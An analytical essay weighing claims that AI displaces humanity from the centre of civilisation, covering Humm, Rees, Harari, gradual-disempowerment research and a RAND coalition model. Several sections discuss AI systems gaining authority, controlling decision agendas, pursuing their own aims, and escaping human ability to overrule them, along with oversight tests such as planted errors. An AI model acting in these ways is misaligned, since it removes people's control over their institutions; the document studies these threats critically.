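# The claim that AI displaces humanity from the centre of civilisation, and how to assess it

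## What is claimed, and by whom

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) displaces humanity from the centre of civilisation comes from a small, recent literature in philosophy, history, computer science and art. Its supporters argue that every civilisation so far has depended on people to think, work and decide, and that a nonhuman intelligence is now taking over that role. This claim is broader than the familiar warnings about lost jobs or dangerous machines. Supporters share a vocabulary, but they disagree about what exactly people are losing and whether to welcome the change or stop it.

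Philipp Humm makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *Beyond the Human*, a cycle of essays, films and images that looks back from an imagined 2045 on the twenty years before it. Humm writes that "we are witnessing an ontological rupture", in which AI displaces humanity from the centre and an "ecocentric" society follows, one that puts the living planet first under the guardianship of an AI. Humm is an artist, not an academic philosopher. ReviewSphere, which announced the project's release from February 2026, lists earlier executive posts at Amazon, Vodafone Europe and T-Mobile USA.

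### Humm's description and Humm's programme

The manifesto in *Beyond the Human* mixes claims about how the world is with proposals for how to run it. The two are worth separating, because someone could accept either without the other.

On the descriptive side, Humm holds that humanity is losing its monopoly on intelligence. For most of history, he argues, people assumed that thinking required a mind with awareness and intentions, but large computational models now produce code, strategy and prose with, in his view, no inner life. He also argues that authority is shifting to optimisation systems, software that keeps adjusting a process to maximise some measured quantity. These systems increasingly run logistics networks, energy grids and financial markets, and Humm thinks no single institution fully understands or controls them. On labour, he argues that learning systems are taking over mental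 work and that robots will later take over physical work. People whose work the economy no longer needs will still cost money to support, so labour "risks becoming a fiscal liability". He adds that poor countries may be losing their route to development, which relied on industries that needed many workers.

The programme starts instead from Humm's argument that every political system leaves the enforcement of limits to the people those limits should restrain, and so sooner or later fails in similar ways. He calls this the "Anthropocentric Limit". He says ancient Egypt lasted because its rulers answered to Ma'at, a principle of cosmic balance, and because the Nile flood was a measure of their performance that they could not fake. In his modern equivalent, "Synthetic Externalization", societies would move their essential ecological, fiscal and procedural limits out of politicians' discretion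 and into automated infrastructure that audits and enforces them. Ideally, the major powers, including the United States and China, would agree on a shared ethical core before the systems grow too large to change.

If the complaint about government is right, it was just as right in 1900, and AI is relevant only as the means of the remedy. The remedy also doesn't follow from the descriptive half of the argument, because a reader could agree that machines are taking over most work and still conclude that governments should tax the machines and keep every decision in human hands.

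Humm also wants to preserve "Human sovereignty", which is in tension with a guardian whose limits politics cannot change. He answers that the guardian would leave democratic deliberation in place and only set the limits within which it happens, with people as "co-author" of the constraints. Whether that amounts to sovereignty depends on who can rewrite the constraints later. If people can, they have kept the final say, and it is hard to see in what political sense they have left the centre. If they cannot, later generations will be bound by constraints that only earlier generations helped to write.

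In one of the project's essays, *Ecocentric Futures after Human Centrality* (2026), Humm is a good deal more careful. There the ecocentric outcome is one plausible trajectory, with continued human rule, accelerating techno-capitalism and authoritarian stabilisation as its competitors. The essay's mechanism is "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with quite different goals to need the same means. AI systems that run energy and infrastructure need a stable biosphere to keep running, so they would protect it whether or not anyone had taught them to care about it. (A planet stable enough for power stations could still be a poor one for orangutans, so the step from there to an ecocentric society is longer than it looks.)

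### What "ontological rupture" means

Ontology is the part of philosophy that asks what kinds of things exist and how they differ. Humm's site opens with a line from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger about technology as "a mode of revealing". According to Iain Thomson, a philosopher who writes on Heidegger, the underlying view is that technology is "an historical mode of ontological disclosure". This means that the technology of an age shapes what people take things to be, so people may see a river as a god in one age and as a supply of electric power in another.

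An ontological rupture is a big change after which the basic categories people used to sort the world, such as human and machine, no longer fit it. By contrast, when zoologists discover a new beetle, they can add it to their existing categories.

The clearest argument for the claim comes from Tobias Rees, a philosopher and visiting fellow at Google, in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview of February 2025. Rees traces the modern contrast between humans and machines to the 1630s. It set living beings, which were open and intelligent and had an inner life, against lifeless mechanisms that could only do what their construction fixed. Words such as agency, creativity and freedom took their modern sense from that contrast. Rees says the AI of the 1950s to the early 2000s still fit it, because engineers wrote the knowledge and rules into the program, which failed when it met a case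 outside the rules. Deep learning systems, which have dominated since the early 2010s, work out patterns from data and can answer questions they have never seen before. He concludes that they have a kind of agency without life or consciousness, and that a division which had held for almost 400 years therefore no longer holds.

The weakest step is Rees's statement that such systems are no longer closed and deterministic. A trained network is still fixed arithmetic, usually with some random choice added at the end, and Rees grants that it cannot revise what it has learned once training stops. Its makers can no longer say in advance what it will do, which makes "tool" a questionable description but may not be enough to make it a new kind of being. The philosopher Shannon Vallor takes the opposite view to Rees in Noema's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. She argues that AI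 systems are mechanical tools that people built to mirror their own minds, and that talk of "superhuman" AI blurs a distinction that still holds and harms human agency.

Even if Rees is right, that tells us very little about who runs things. He thinks of AI as a relation, not a competitor, and hopes for a symbiosis in which people think thoughts they could not think alone. He distinguishes this from a gradual dependency in which people hand over their decisions until they can barely make any. So the categories could break down while people stayed fully in charge. People could also lose control while the categories held, as a conquered people loses control of its world without anyone doubting that the conquerors are human. These are separate events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. ReviewSphere's announcement of Humm's project nevertheless joins them in a single definition,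 in which people's grasp of what is real breaks down and humanity stops being the "primary author" of the civilisation it lives in.

Rees and Humm also disagree, though neither remarks on it, about the age of the assumption that AI is said to break. Humm says the assumption held for most of history. Rees considers it a seventeenth-century European idea whose end would close the modern period, which leaves open what people thought of themselves before then.

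"Nonhuman intelligence" here means AI systems that reason, plan and act, whether or not they have any inner experience. In a 2024 podcast conversation transcribed by The Singju Post, the historian Yuval Noah Harari used a stronger word, "alien", because AI analyses information, makes decisions and invents things in a fundamentally different way from people, whereas "artificial" suggests an artefact under human control. None of these writers assumes that the machines are conscious, so proof that AI systems feel nothing would not refute the claim. The definition excludes much of the software that schedules trains or balances a power grid, because it neither reasons nor plans in any rich sense. If such software counted, the displacement would be decades old and would have little to do with AI.

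### Four senses of "centre"

Writers on AI use "centre" as a metaphor for at least four things: self-image (people think themselves special), ability (people are the most capable beings around), work (production needs people) and authority (people make the important decisions). Displacement means losing the central place in one or more of these senses.

People can easily have one of these without the others. Slave economies depended on the work of people who decided nothing. A king can rule without being the ablest person in the kingdom, and a landlord can live well from an estate that does not need his labour.

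*Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution* (Erik Cambria, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents AI as the fourth blow to human pride. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The paper builds on Sigmund Freud's list of three earlier blows, in which Copernicus moved the Earth from the middle of the universe, Darwin put people among the animals, and Freud himself showed that the conscious self is not master of the mind. Whether Copernicus's theory actually hurt people's pride is a question for historians. Cambria and colleagues define the fourth blow as the displacement of humans from the "perceived apex of intelligence", so decentring in this sense is a change in what people believe about themselves.

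Cambria and colleagues say that they avoid claims of broad "cognitive superiority" and speak only of strong performance on tasks under specified conditions. Yet in their conclusion they credit AI with superhuman performance in fields from scientific discovery to generative art, and in one case study they go beyond ability to authority, describing human officials as no longer the sole arbiters of complex policy. Their best evidence is of ability: AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does in hours what took human teams months or years, and AlphaGo beat professional players at the board game Go. Neither result is evidence of whether people now think less of themselves, and the paper reports no data on that.

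Harari is mainly concerned with authority. In August 2026 he spoke with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who had recently heard from Elon Musk that within ten years AI would far surpass people and largely escape their control. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, Harari accepts that AI may well pull ahead intellectually in that time. He thinks the outcome depends on whether people let that lead turn into political and social control.

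Harari's worked example is finance. In ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation of part of the interview, he treats money as a series of devices for creating trust between strangers. Gold gave way to paper and then to bonds and shares, and few people now understand the whole system. Because AI handles the mathematics easily, he expects people to hand it more and more of the decisions, and he expects it to design instruments that no human can understand. In his scenario, a market then collapses. Advisers tell a president that they do not know why, and that the AI recommends a measure it has not explained. The president still has the formal power to refuse the measure, but no grounds for doing so.

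That scene goes beyond delegation, which means handing a task or a decision to an AI system while keeping the power to take it back. A government that can no longer judge the advice it follows has that power only formally. Harari worries about accountability for a similar reason. In *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧*, a Chinese version of the interview by 数智奔流 (2026), he points out that a human chief executive who thinks of breaking the law to save the company also thinks about prison. An AI chief executive would have no such fear, which is one of his reasons for opposing legal personhood for AI systems.

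### Has happened, is under way, is coming

These writers also shift between saying that AI has displaced humanity, is displacing it, and will displace it. Showing that the displacement has happened requires a record of it. Showing that it is under way requires a trend and some reason to think the trend will not stop halfway. A forecast requires an argument about what will drive the displacement and what could prevent it.

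| | Main sense of "centre" | Already here or under way | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humm | Authority and work | Machines coordinate infrastructure; mental work is shifting to them | An ecocentric society under an AI guardian |
| Rees | Self-image | The human–machine distinction has stopped working | Perhaps a symbiosis of people and AI |
| Cambria and colleagues | Self-image, with evidence from ability | People are losing their perceived place at the top of intelligence | Cooperation at first, then unclear |
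| Harari | Authority | Trust is moving to algorithms; people still have control | Loss of control within ten years if the race goes on |

Humm is the least clear about when the change happens. He presents the rupture as something people are already witnessing and the ecocentric civilisation as approaching, while ReviewSphere's announcement says only that AI "may" constitute a rupture. The 2045 setting adds to the difficulty because it presents forecasts as accounts of past events. The illustrated serial relates that within a year of 2025 people "stopped typing questions into search bars", which is acceptable in fiction but isn't evidence.

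Other writers make the claim only about the future. In *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, Nayef Al-Rodhan warns that humans may become the first species to engineer the end of its own primacy, but adds that they can still choose another path.

Harari insists that people are still in control in 2026, and he calls talk of inevitability a way for the builders of AI to escape responsibility. cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*, a commentary on the interview, reports his view that people may have crossed critical thresholds by 2028 and that by 2036 it will almost certainly be too late. This forecast assumes that the AI race continues, so it would not be refuted if governments slowed the race and nothing terrible happened. It fails only if the race continues and people are still plainly in charge in the later 2030s.

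Harari's claim about the present, that trust is already passing from people to AI, is easier to check but weaker. He offers cryptocurrencies and news feeds as proof. But Bitcoin, for example, runs on published rules that people wrote and can change by agreement. Trust in it may reflect distrust of bankers, but it is hardly trust in a reasoning machine. News feeds are a better example because learning systems do choose what appears in them. Even so, companies set the goal for those systems, and reading a feed doesn't amount to trusting it.

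### The charge of vagueness

An obvious objection to these statements is that they are too broad to be proved wrong. "Losing its monopoly over intelligence" could describe a world in which AI runs every ministry or one in which a program plays chess well. Humm writes that authority "begins to migrate" but gives no amount, starting point or level at which the migration would be complete. Because "centre" has several meanings, a writer can show that the claim holds in a sense that is easy to prove, then assert it in a harder one.

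A defender can fairly answer that this complaint applies to the slogans, and that the claims behind them are definite. Humm's premise about labour concerns how much production depends on human work, which economists can measure. Harari describes a financial crisis in which a government takes a major step on an AI system's advice and nobody in the country can say why it should work. That is specific enough to recognise if it happened. Cambria and colleagues go furthest, proposing to track how often people rely on AI when unsure and whether they defer to it too much or too little. They would also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same tasks, and follow users over years to see whether their skills decay.

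This answer is good but incomplete, because the indicators would mostly pick up delegation. Reliance can rise even while people check the results and could stop tomorrow. Airline passengers rely completely on the pilot, but that doesn't mean pilots have taken power over them. To show that reliance had led to a loss of authority, a defender would also have to show that taking the decision back had become impossible or ruinously expensive.

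The defender would also have to stop treating disagreement as a psychological symptom, because as long as it is treated that way, no observation can count against the claim. Rees attributes doubts about whether AI is "really" intelligent to a defensive impulse and nostalgia for human exceptionalism. Cambria and colleagues, drawing on Freud, diagnose denial in those who call AI a mere tool and "catastrophic projection" in those who imagine it as a rival that will take control. Together these diagnoses cover nearly everyone who might disagree. The diagnosis of projection seems to apply even to Harari, who said in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) that fascism is not the worst case because "fascism is still human".

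## What would have to be observed for the claim to hold

To test a claim of displacement, someone has to say in advance what to measure, what level would show displacement, and which result would count against the claim. Supporters have done parts of this. Cambria and colleagues propose measurements but no such level. Harari gives dates and a vivid scenario, with very little to measure before then.

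### A test for each sense of "centre"

Each sense of "centre" needs its own test, because people can lose one kind of central place and keep another. The thresholds in the table are high because the claim is about civilisation, not a single trade or game. They are also matters of judgement, so a reader can set lower ones, provided they do so before looking at the evidence.

| Sense of "centre" | What to observe | Threshold for displacement | Finding that would count against it |
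|---|---|---|---|
| Self-image | Repeated surveys and experiments on whether people think humans are special, and why | Most people in several unrelated cultures give up the belief, and AI is the reason | The belief holds steady while people move its basis, say from reasoning to feeling |
| Ability | Results of people, machines and mixed teams on the same tasks | Machines beat the best people in most fields, and adding a person no longer improves the result | Mixed teams keep winning, or the machines' lead stays within tasks that have checkable answers |
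| Work | Labour share, employment, and what happens to output when people stop working | Most production could carry on for a year without most of its workers | Labour share and employment stay in their historical range after AI use has become general |
| Authority | Who can settle important decisions, and who can overturn them | In most major institutions, people can no longer overrule the AI systems except at ruinous cost | People regularly overrule the systems, and the outcome follows the people |

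If the claim is about humanity's self-image, testing it requires measuring people's beliefs and showing that AI caused any change in them. People who think less of humanity because of climate change may no longer see it as central, but that wouldn't be evidence of displacement by AI.

The clause about mixed teams is there because a machine that outperforms every living person may still do better with a person's help. People would then still be useful, even though they were no longer the best at the task.

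For work, the usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to human work. It measures what work earns rather than whether production needs it. Wages could collapse because workers had lost their bargaining power, even if every factory still depended on them. A general strike would be a more direct test. If most workers in a country stayed at home and the shops remained stocked, people would no longer be at the centre of civilisation in this sense.

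Passing one of these tests would not be enough to support a claim about civilisation. The change would also have to reach across many domains, be hard to reverse, break with the trend that came before AI, and leave power with the machines rather than their owners. The last condition matters mostly for authority, because humanity's self-image could collapse no matter who owned the machines.

### Breadth, reversal and a break from trend

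*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) sets out conditions on breadth and reversal for a related purpose. People were calling AI "transformative" and meaning anything from better banking software to a second industrial revolution, so the paper proposes grades of transformation. All the grades involve "practically irreversible change", defined as change that no motivated group, whatever its will, knowledge and resources, could undo once it has occurred. The paper also separates breadth (how many parts of life the change reaches) from extremity (how large it is by the standards of its time).

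*Narrowly transformative* AI could bring such change mainly to one domain, as nuclear weapons did to warfare. *Transformative* AI could bring it to most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A pervasive rise in productivity would be one sign of this. *Radically transformative* AI could also change the measures of human progress and wellbeing as drastically as farming or the industrial revolution did, or reverse trends that people had thought irreversible.

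Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted to help people prepare, so these grades describe potential and can't show that a displacement has already happened. The examples also show that irreversibility proves little by itself. They mention the QWERTY keyboard, a probably inferior layout that typists have kept since the 1870s because changing it is too much trouble. Electricity is a more serious case, since cutting it off now would probably kill a great many people, but nobody thinks electricity governs them.

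Even the top grade doesn't imply displacement. The industrial revolution reached it, yet people ran the factories, banks and parliaments throughout. Conversely, a country might hand every decision to AI systems and grow no faster than before. So the grades help assess breadth and reversal, but they don't measure who is in charge.

It is hard to observe whether an arrangement can be reversed, because until someone tries to undo it, it looks the same either way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore break permanent disempowerment into stages: consequential authority passes to AI systems, people's real influence erodes, and then the realistic means of restoring it disappear. They insist that each stage needs separate evidence, and that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, since people may still have the right to decide, a replacement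 for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo tries to quantify the last stage by modelling the time until an institution can no longer take its work back. Sahoo sets the erosion of institutional capacity at 8 per cent a year and atrophy from disuse at 9 per cent. The erosion figure rests partly on older research into how much knowledge organisations lose when they outsource. Sahoo also tries erosion rates from 3 to 15 per cent. Capacity would take about 23 years to halve at a steady 3 per cent, but only a little over four years at 15 per cent. The figures can help an institution decide what to measure in its own staff, but they can't yet date a point of no return.

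A "rupture" also requires a break from the earlier trend. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the industrial revolution a "phase transition" after which "the old parameters no longer hold". To test for a similar break, a researcher would estimate the trend from data that predate the spread of AI, project it forward with a margin of error, and check whether later data leave that margin and stay outside it. Growth at a steady percentage curves upwards on an ordinary graph but is a straight line on a logarithmic one, so a bend shows a change in the growth rate only on the logarithmic graph.

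A slow process can still end in a break, as when cooling water freezes. But if people lost influence at the same modest rate for two centuries, with AI as the latest cause, they would have been displaced, but "rupture" would be the wrong word. That is awkward for supporters of the claim, because the most detailed account of how people might lose their place describes a gradual process.

### Institutions that need people

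The account comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025), which defines disempowerment as losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. Machines don't have to seize power for this to happen, whether the loss is relative (people stay well off) or absolute (they can no longer meet basic needs).

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, cultures and states serve human preferences fairly well at present. This is partly because people control them explicitly, such as by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs staff, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that let its population starve would soon have no army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI can do all this work more cheaply, institutions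 will no longer need people and will lose an incentive to treat them well.

Explicit control then weakens as well. People without wages have less to spend, so companies give less weight to what they want. Voters find it harder to judge laws that AI systems draft and administer. The domains also affect each other, since money buys political influence and media attention, and politics and culture shape the rules for making money. An institution that limited its use of AI for the sake of its people would risk losing to a rival that did not.

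*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by one of the paper's authors, argues that companies and governments don't intrinsically care about anyone. They pursue aims such as quarterly profits or national security, and for now the best ways to achieve them involve people. The post adds that distrust of AI may not stop the process, because competition can force an organisation to delegate to an AI system it doesn't trust but can't do without.

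The argument predicts that institutions neglect people they don't need. Pensioners are a difficulty for it, because rich countries spend heavily on people who have stopped working for good. A defender would answer that pensioners vote and that workers expect to grow old themselves, so the state still has to please people it needs. That is plausible, but it means that the vote can provide some of the protection. The decisive observation would be a country where most people were no longer useful to the state but still had the vote. If its government went on serving them for decades, that would be strong evidence against the argument from need.

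Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each domain:

- **Economy:** the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, how much money those systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between industries that rely on AI and those that rely on people.
- **Culture:** how much widely consumed content AI produces, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are.
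- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation (a rough sign of whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in courts, policy and security, and whether democratic procedures still change outcomes.

The proposed observations vary in quality. Complex legislation is weak evidence, because tax codes were unreadable long before language models existed. A rising share of AI-made content shows that people are reading what machines write, but it is little evidence of who decides what gets published. Whether elections still change outcomes is by far the best test, because it concerns control directly. It is also the slowest to measure, since each country provides only one observation every few years.

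### Machines or their owners

Even if all these indicators moved in the predicted direction, AI might not be what is gaining power. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the views of 272 experts, one anonymous participant imagined people delegating their decisions to tools from just two AI companies, and expected this to increase the "de facto influence of the corporate owners". In that case, most people would lose power to those owners.

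*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, develops this into a rival explanation. It agrees that wages could disappear, but argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would be capital income and go to human owners. If they did earn wages, their numbers would multiply until competition drove those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them heavily. In culture, machines might produce most of what people see, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. The notes also challenge the idea that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose power without noticing, since they would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them.

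This last step depends on alignment, meaning that AI systems reliably pursue the aims their operators intend. The notes predict extreme concentration of power among people if AI is aligned. If it isn't, they argue that the danger comes from the misaligned systems, and that "gradual disempowerment" adds less than it seems to. They accept that all humans could lose power even with alignment solved, but their guess is that this is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. The argument behind that guess matters more than the number. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* argues similarly that aligned AI empowers whoever controls it, because they need fewer and fewer other people.

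David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in an interview with Robert Wiblin that owning everything at the start doesn't guarantee keeping it. He gave the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution but mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that grew up. He also pointed to kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads.

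The history of aristocrats and kings is fair evidence against the view that ownership is enough to keep power. It is weaker evidence that AI systems would gain the power that people lost, because aristocrats lost ground to manufacturers and kings to parliaments, and both groups were made up of people who could own property and hold office. For the parallel to work, AI systems would need some way of holding resources for themselves.

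*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", corporations through which the law could let AI agents act and hold assets. It considers the objection that A-corps would speed up human disempowerment, and replies that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and that an A-corp's human owner would have little reason to let the company's money serve an AI's private goals. The reply about voting is the weaker of the two, because Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose its influence for the same reasons that would lead people to create A-corps.

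*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also sketches a route that needs no legal change. Around twenty AI companies compete, and the most profitable systems turn out to be those that sometimes pursue their own aims. People come to accept this. Those who object deploy less AI and fall behind, so the share of resources that serves any person's wishes shrinks, and no human group wins. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise makes the general point that, although a government can gain control at the people's expense, several parties can also lose control together.

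The most useful cases for telling machine rule from rule by owners are those in which an AI system does something its owners don't want. If the owners can redirect it, replace it or switch it off, then power has passed to them. When the owners are happy with what the system does, observers can't tell which of the two is in control. It also doesn't matter much who does the work, because a minister who asks for a different policy and gets it still has authority, even if software drafted every line.

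### Counting who can decide

Collective decisions can be analysed more exactly using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes this approach. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would leave it unable to do so.

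They track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. They also identify three ways people lose influence over decisions. Disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in decisions. AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain decision-making power of their own. Agenda control means that an AI system shapes which alternatives the human decision-makers can consider.

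A hypothetical company board has five members and decides by simple majority. Any three members can settle a vote but no two can, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems replace people one seat at a time.

| AI members out of five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
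| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, the three people can still carry a vote if they all agree, and the AI members can't carry one alone. With three AI members, the positions reverse. The first replacement changed the coalitions more than this seemingly decisive third one, cutting the all-human ones from ten to four. The board has ten minimal coalitions of three members each throughout, so the change appears only in who belongs to them, not in their number or size.

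Disenfranchisement instead reduces the number of people needed to make a decision. If the board abolishes two seats and software does the work of the people who held them, three people remain and any two can decide. Every coalition is still human, but the minimum size has fallen from three to two.

The table overstates the people's influence because it treats members as independent, when two AI members running on the same model would probably vote alike. They would then need only one human ally to win a vote, while the people would all have to agree. Two AI members could easily share a model in practice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites a 2025 estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections.

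Control of the agenda can shift power even when the same people keep their seats. Suppose five people hold all the seats at a company, and an AI system only prepares the shortlist of options. The company could build a factory, buy a rival or pay off its debt. Two members rank the factory first, then the rival, then the debt. Two rank the rival first, then the debt, then the factory. The fifth ranks the debt first, then the factory, then the rival.

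The system can produce any of the three results by leaving one option off the shortlist. If it leaves off the debt, the factory beats the rival by three votes to two. If it leaves off the factory, the rival beats the debt by four to one. If it leaves off the rival, the debt beats the factory by three to two. In each case, all ten coalitions remain human, everybody votes freely, and the system makes no false statements.

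This much power depends on the members' preferences running in a circle. If one option could beat both of the others, the system could keep it from winning by hiding it but couldn't choose freely among all three. Board members could also ask for the missing option, if they knew about it. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview, Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the routes, because the options that an AI system excludes "are just not there anymore". A fairly easy check is to have somebody review a sample of the rejected options. Secretaries and civil servants have always had some of this power, so the right comparison is with a human-made shortlist, not an imaginary neutral one.

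The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat it as the point of irreversibility, from which an institution can measure its distance. But the condition doesn't depend on who is in the coalition. A human dictator satisfies it, and so does a committee of five people that can act only unanimously, since its one minimal coalition is the whole committee. The end state is evidence of displacement only if the coalition consists of machines.

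Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not be able to leave that state: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. The first reason assumes that the systems are already in control. An organisation can test for the other two now, and Moon and Boudreaux recommend that it do so by checking whether it still has the staff and knowledge to return decisions to humans. They also want minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military decisions and critical infrastructure.

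The model works best where written rules specify who votes. Markets and cultures have no such rules, and much of the claimed displacement happens there. Even on a board, a person who approves whatever the software recommends counts as a full human member in the model.

### Heavy use and lost power

A more general objection is that figures on AI use can't separate use that gives people power from use that takes it away. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they wouldn't necessarily be disempowered in any important sense, and many would be getting more done. Boudreaux says AI has in many ways increased his own agency, since he can now build simulations he never thought he could.

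The objection is correct and removes a lot of the easy evidence, but measurement is still possible. The same post suggests interviewing the people involved, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and testing human overseers by sending them cases they ought to flag. The last idea is particularly good because it helps interpret the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that people reject, which Boudreaux lists as a warning sign. A low rate may mean that people have stopped thinking or that the recommendations are right. If overseers approve wrong recommendations planted by a researcher, the low rate is no longer ambiguous. A commenter on the post notes that institutions can also fail to act on errors their overseers catch, for example because they fear liability, and planted errors would miss that. For individual users, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) grades conversations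 with the AI model Claude by signs such as whether someone has difficulty functioning without it.

A stricter answer starts from what power is. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. On that definition, a person whom an AI system keeps comfortable may have very little power, because they could not have got anything else if they had wanted it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) turns a related idea into an index for a person who takes advice from an AI system. In simplified notation:

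Dis(t) = V(alone) − E[V(t)]

V(alone) is the value of what the person could have attained at the outset with no adviser. E[V(t)] is the expected value of how things go from time t onwards, after a period of taking advice. Both use the goals the person had at the beginning. A positive index means the relationship has left the person worse off by those goals, and a negative one means they are better off, however much they rely on the advice.

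This index distinguishes reliance from loss, which usage counts can't do. But nobody can observe what a particular person would have attained alone, so a researcher would have to compare similar groups with and without the adviser. The index also holds people's original goals fixed, so it leaves out the case in which advice gradually changes what they want. That omission matters for self-image and culture, where changed wants would be a large part of any displacement.

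### Which past to compare with

The other serious objection is to the premise that institutions serve people fairly well now, since perhaps they never did. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. They concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagree with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lose, which happened without AI. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* concedes much of this objection. It says one could argue that the process is already under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics, which makes it unclear how far back to trace it.

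Kulveit and colleagues' argument can survive this objection with a weaker premise, that the need for people has limited how badly institutions treat them. Serfs had no vote and their lords didn't serve them well, but the lords needed them to bring in the harvest. Workers could strike and soldiers could mutiny. On this reading, AI threatens that leverage, which people had even under governments that nobody would call fair. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which rejects much of the paper, accepts a version of this. Cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, but they would not have to once AI made human labour obsolete.

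The objection is a bigger problem for the idea of a rupture. If ordinary citizens had little influence in 1990, finding the same in 2030 would show nothing about AI. The comparison has to be with what people could do before, such as stop production by striking or vote out a government, using the same measure at both dates. Gilens and Page also found some people prevailing over others, which can't count as an early stage of machine rule. A supporter who dates the decline from the rise of television advertising has a longer record to cite, but can no longer say that AI broke the pattern.

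## How the claim differs from the view that technology drives history

Technological determinism, which predates worries about AI, is the view that technology follows its own course and that this course determines how societies develop. Most historians of technology reject it, and some critics think that those who claim AI displaces humanity make the same error about AI. The critics are partly right, because supporters of the claim have borrowed several habits of thought from determinism. But determinists never held the supporters' central idea, that the machine itself starts to act.

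### What determinists argued

Karl Marx gave this view its classic slogan in 1847, when he wrote that the hand-mill produces a society of feudal lords and the steam-mill one of industrial capitalists. The claim about the hand-mill is historically doubtful. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, cites work by the medievalist Marc Bloch suggesting that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills because a central water mill made it easier to collect dues. If so, the lords chose the type of mill rather than owing their position to it.

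In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked how much of the view that technology drives history holds up once it is stated carefully. He thought technology develops in a roughly fixed order, so that no society could build hydroelectric plants before it had mastered steam. As evidence, he noted that inventors often make the same discovery independently, that technology advances in small steps, and that scientists can roughly predict decades ahead what it will make possible. He admitted that this evidence fell well short of proof. His better argument is that an invention depends on what the industry around it can make. Hero of Alexandria invented a steam engine in antiquity, but James Watt and Matthew Boulton still struggled in the eighteenth century to fit a piston to its cylinder, because hardly any industry could work metal that accurately.

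Heilbroner also thought that a technology shapes society through the workers it needs. Late medieval craftsmen could work at home and largely set their own hours. A steam mill needed less skilled workers who came to the factory and kept to its timetable, and managers to supervise them. The technology doesn't determine who owns the mill, though. The Soviet Union had much the same machinery as the capitalist countries, so Heilbroner suggested that steam gave society the industrial manager, not the capitalist. He predicted that the computer age would bring "the technician and the bureaucrat", but left open whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge of them.

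He called this position "soft determinism" and limited it to one period of history. Under a market system, inventions spread because they are profitable, without anyone deciding that society should have them. Technology then feels like an outside force, especially while governments have few means of steering it. So machines seem to drive history only under certain institutions, which people built and could change.

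Merritt Roe Smith made the distinction between hard and soft technological determinism standard in *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection he edited with the historian Leo Marx. Hard determinists hold that technology itself has the power to bring about social change. Soft determinists treat it as one strong cause among economic, political and cultural ones. According to Brian Martin, who reviewed the book, Heilbroner had by then moved further from determinism, to the view that technology and society shape each other.

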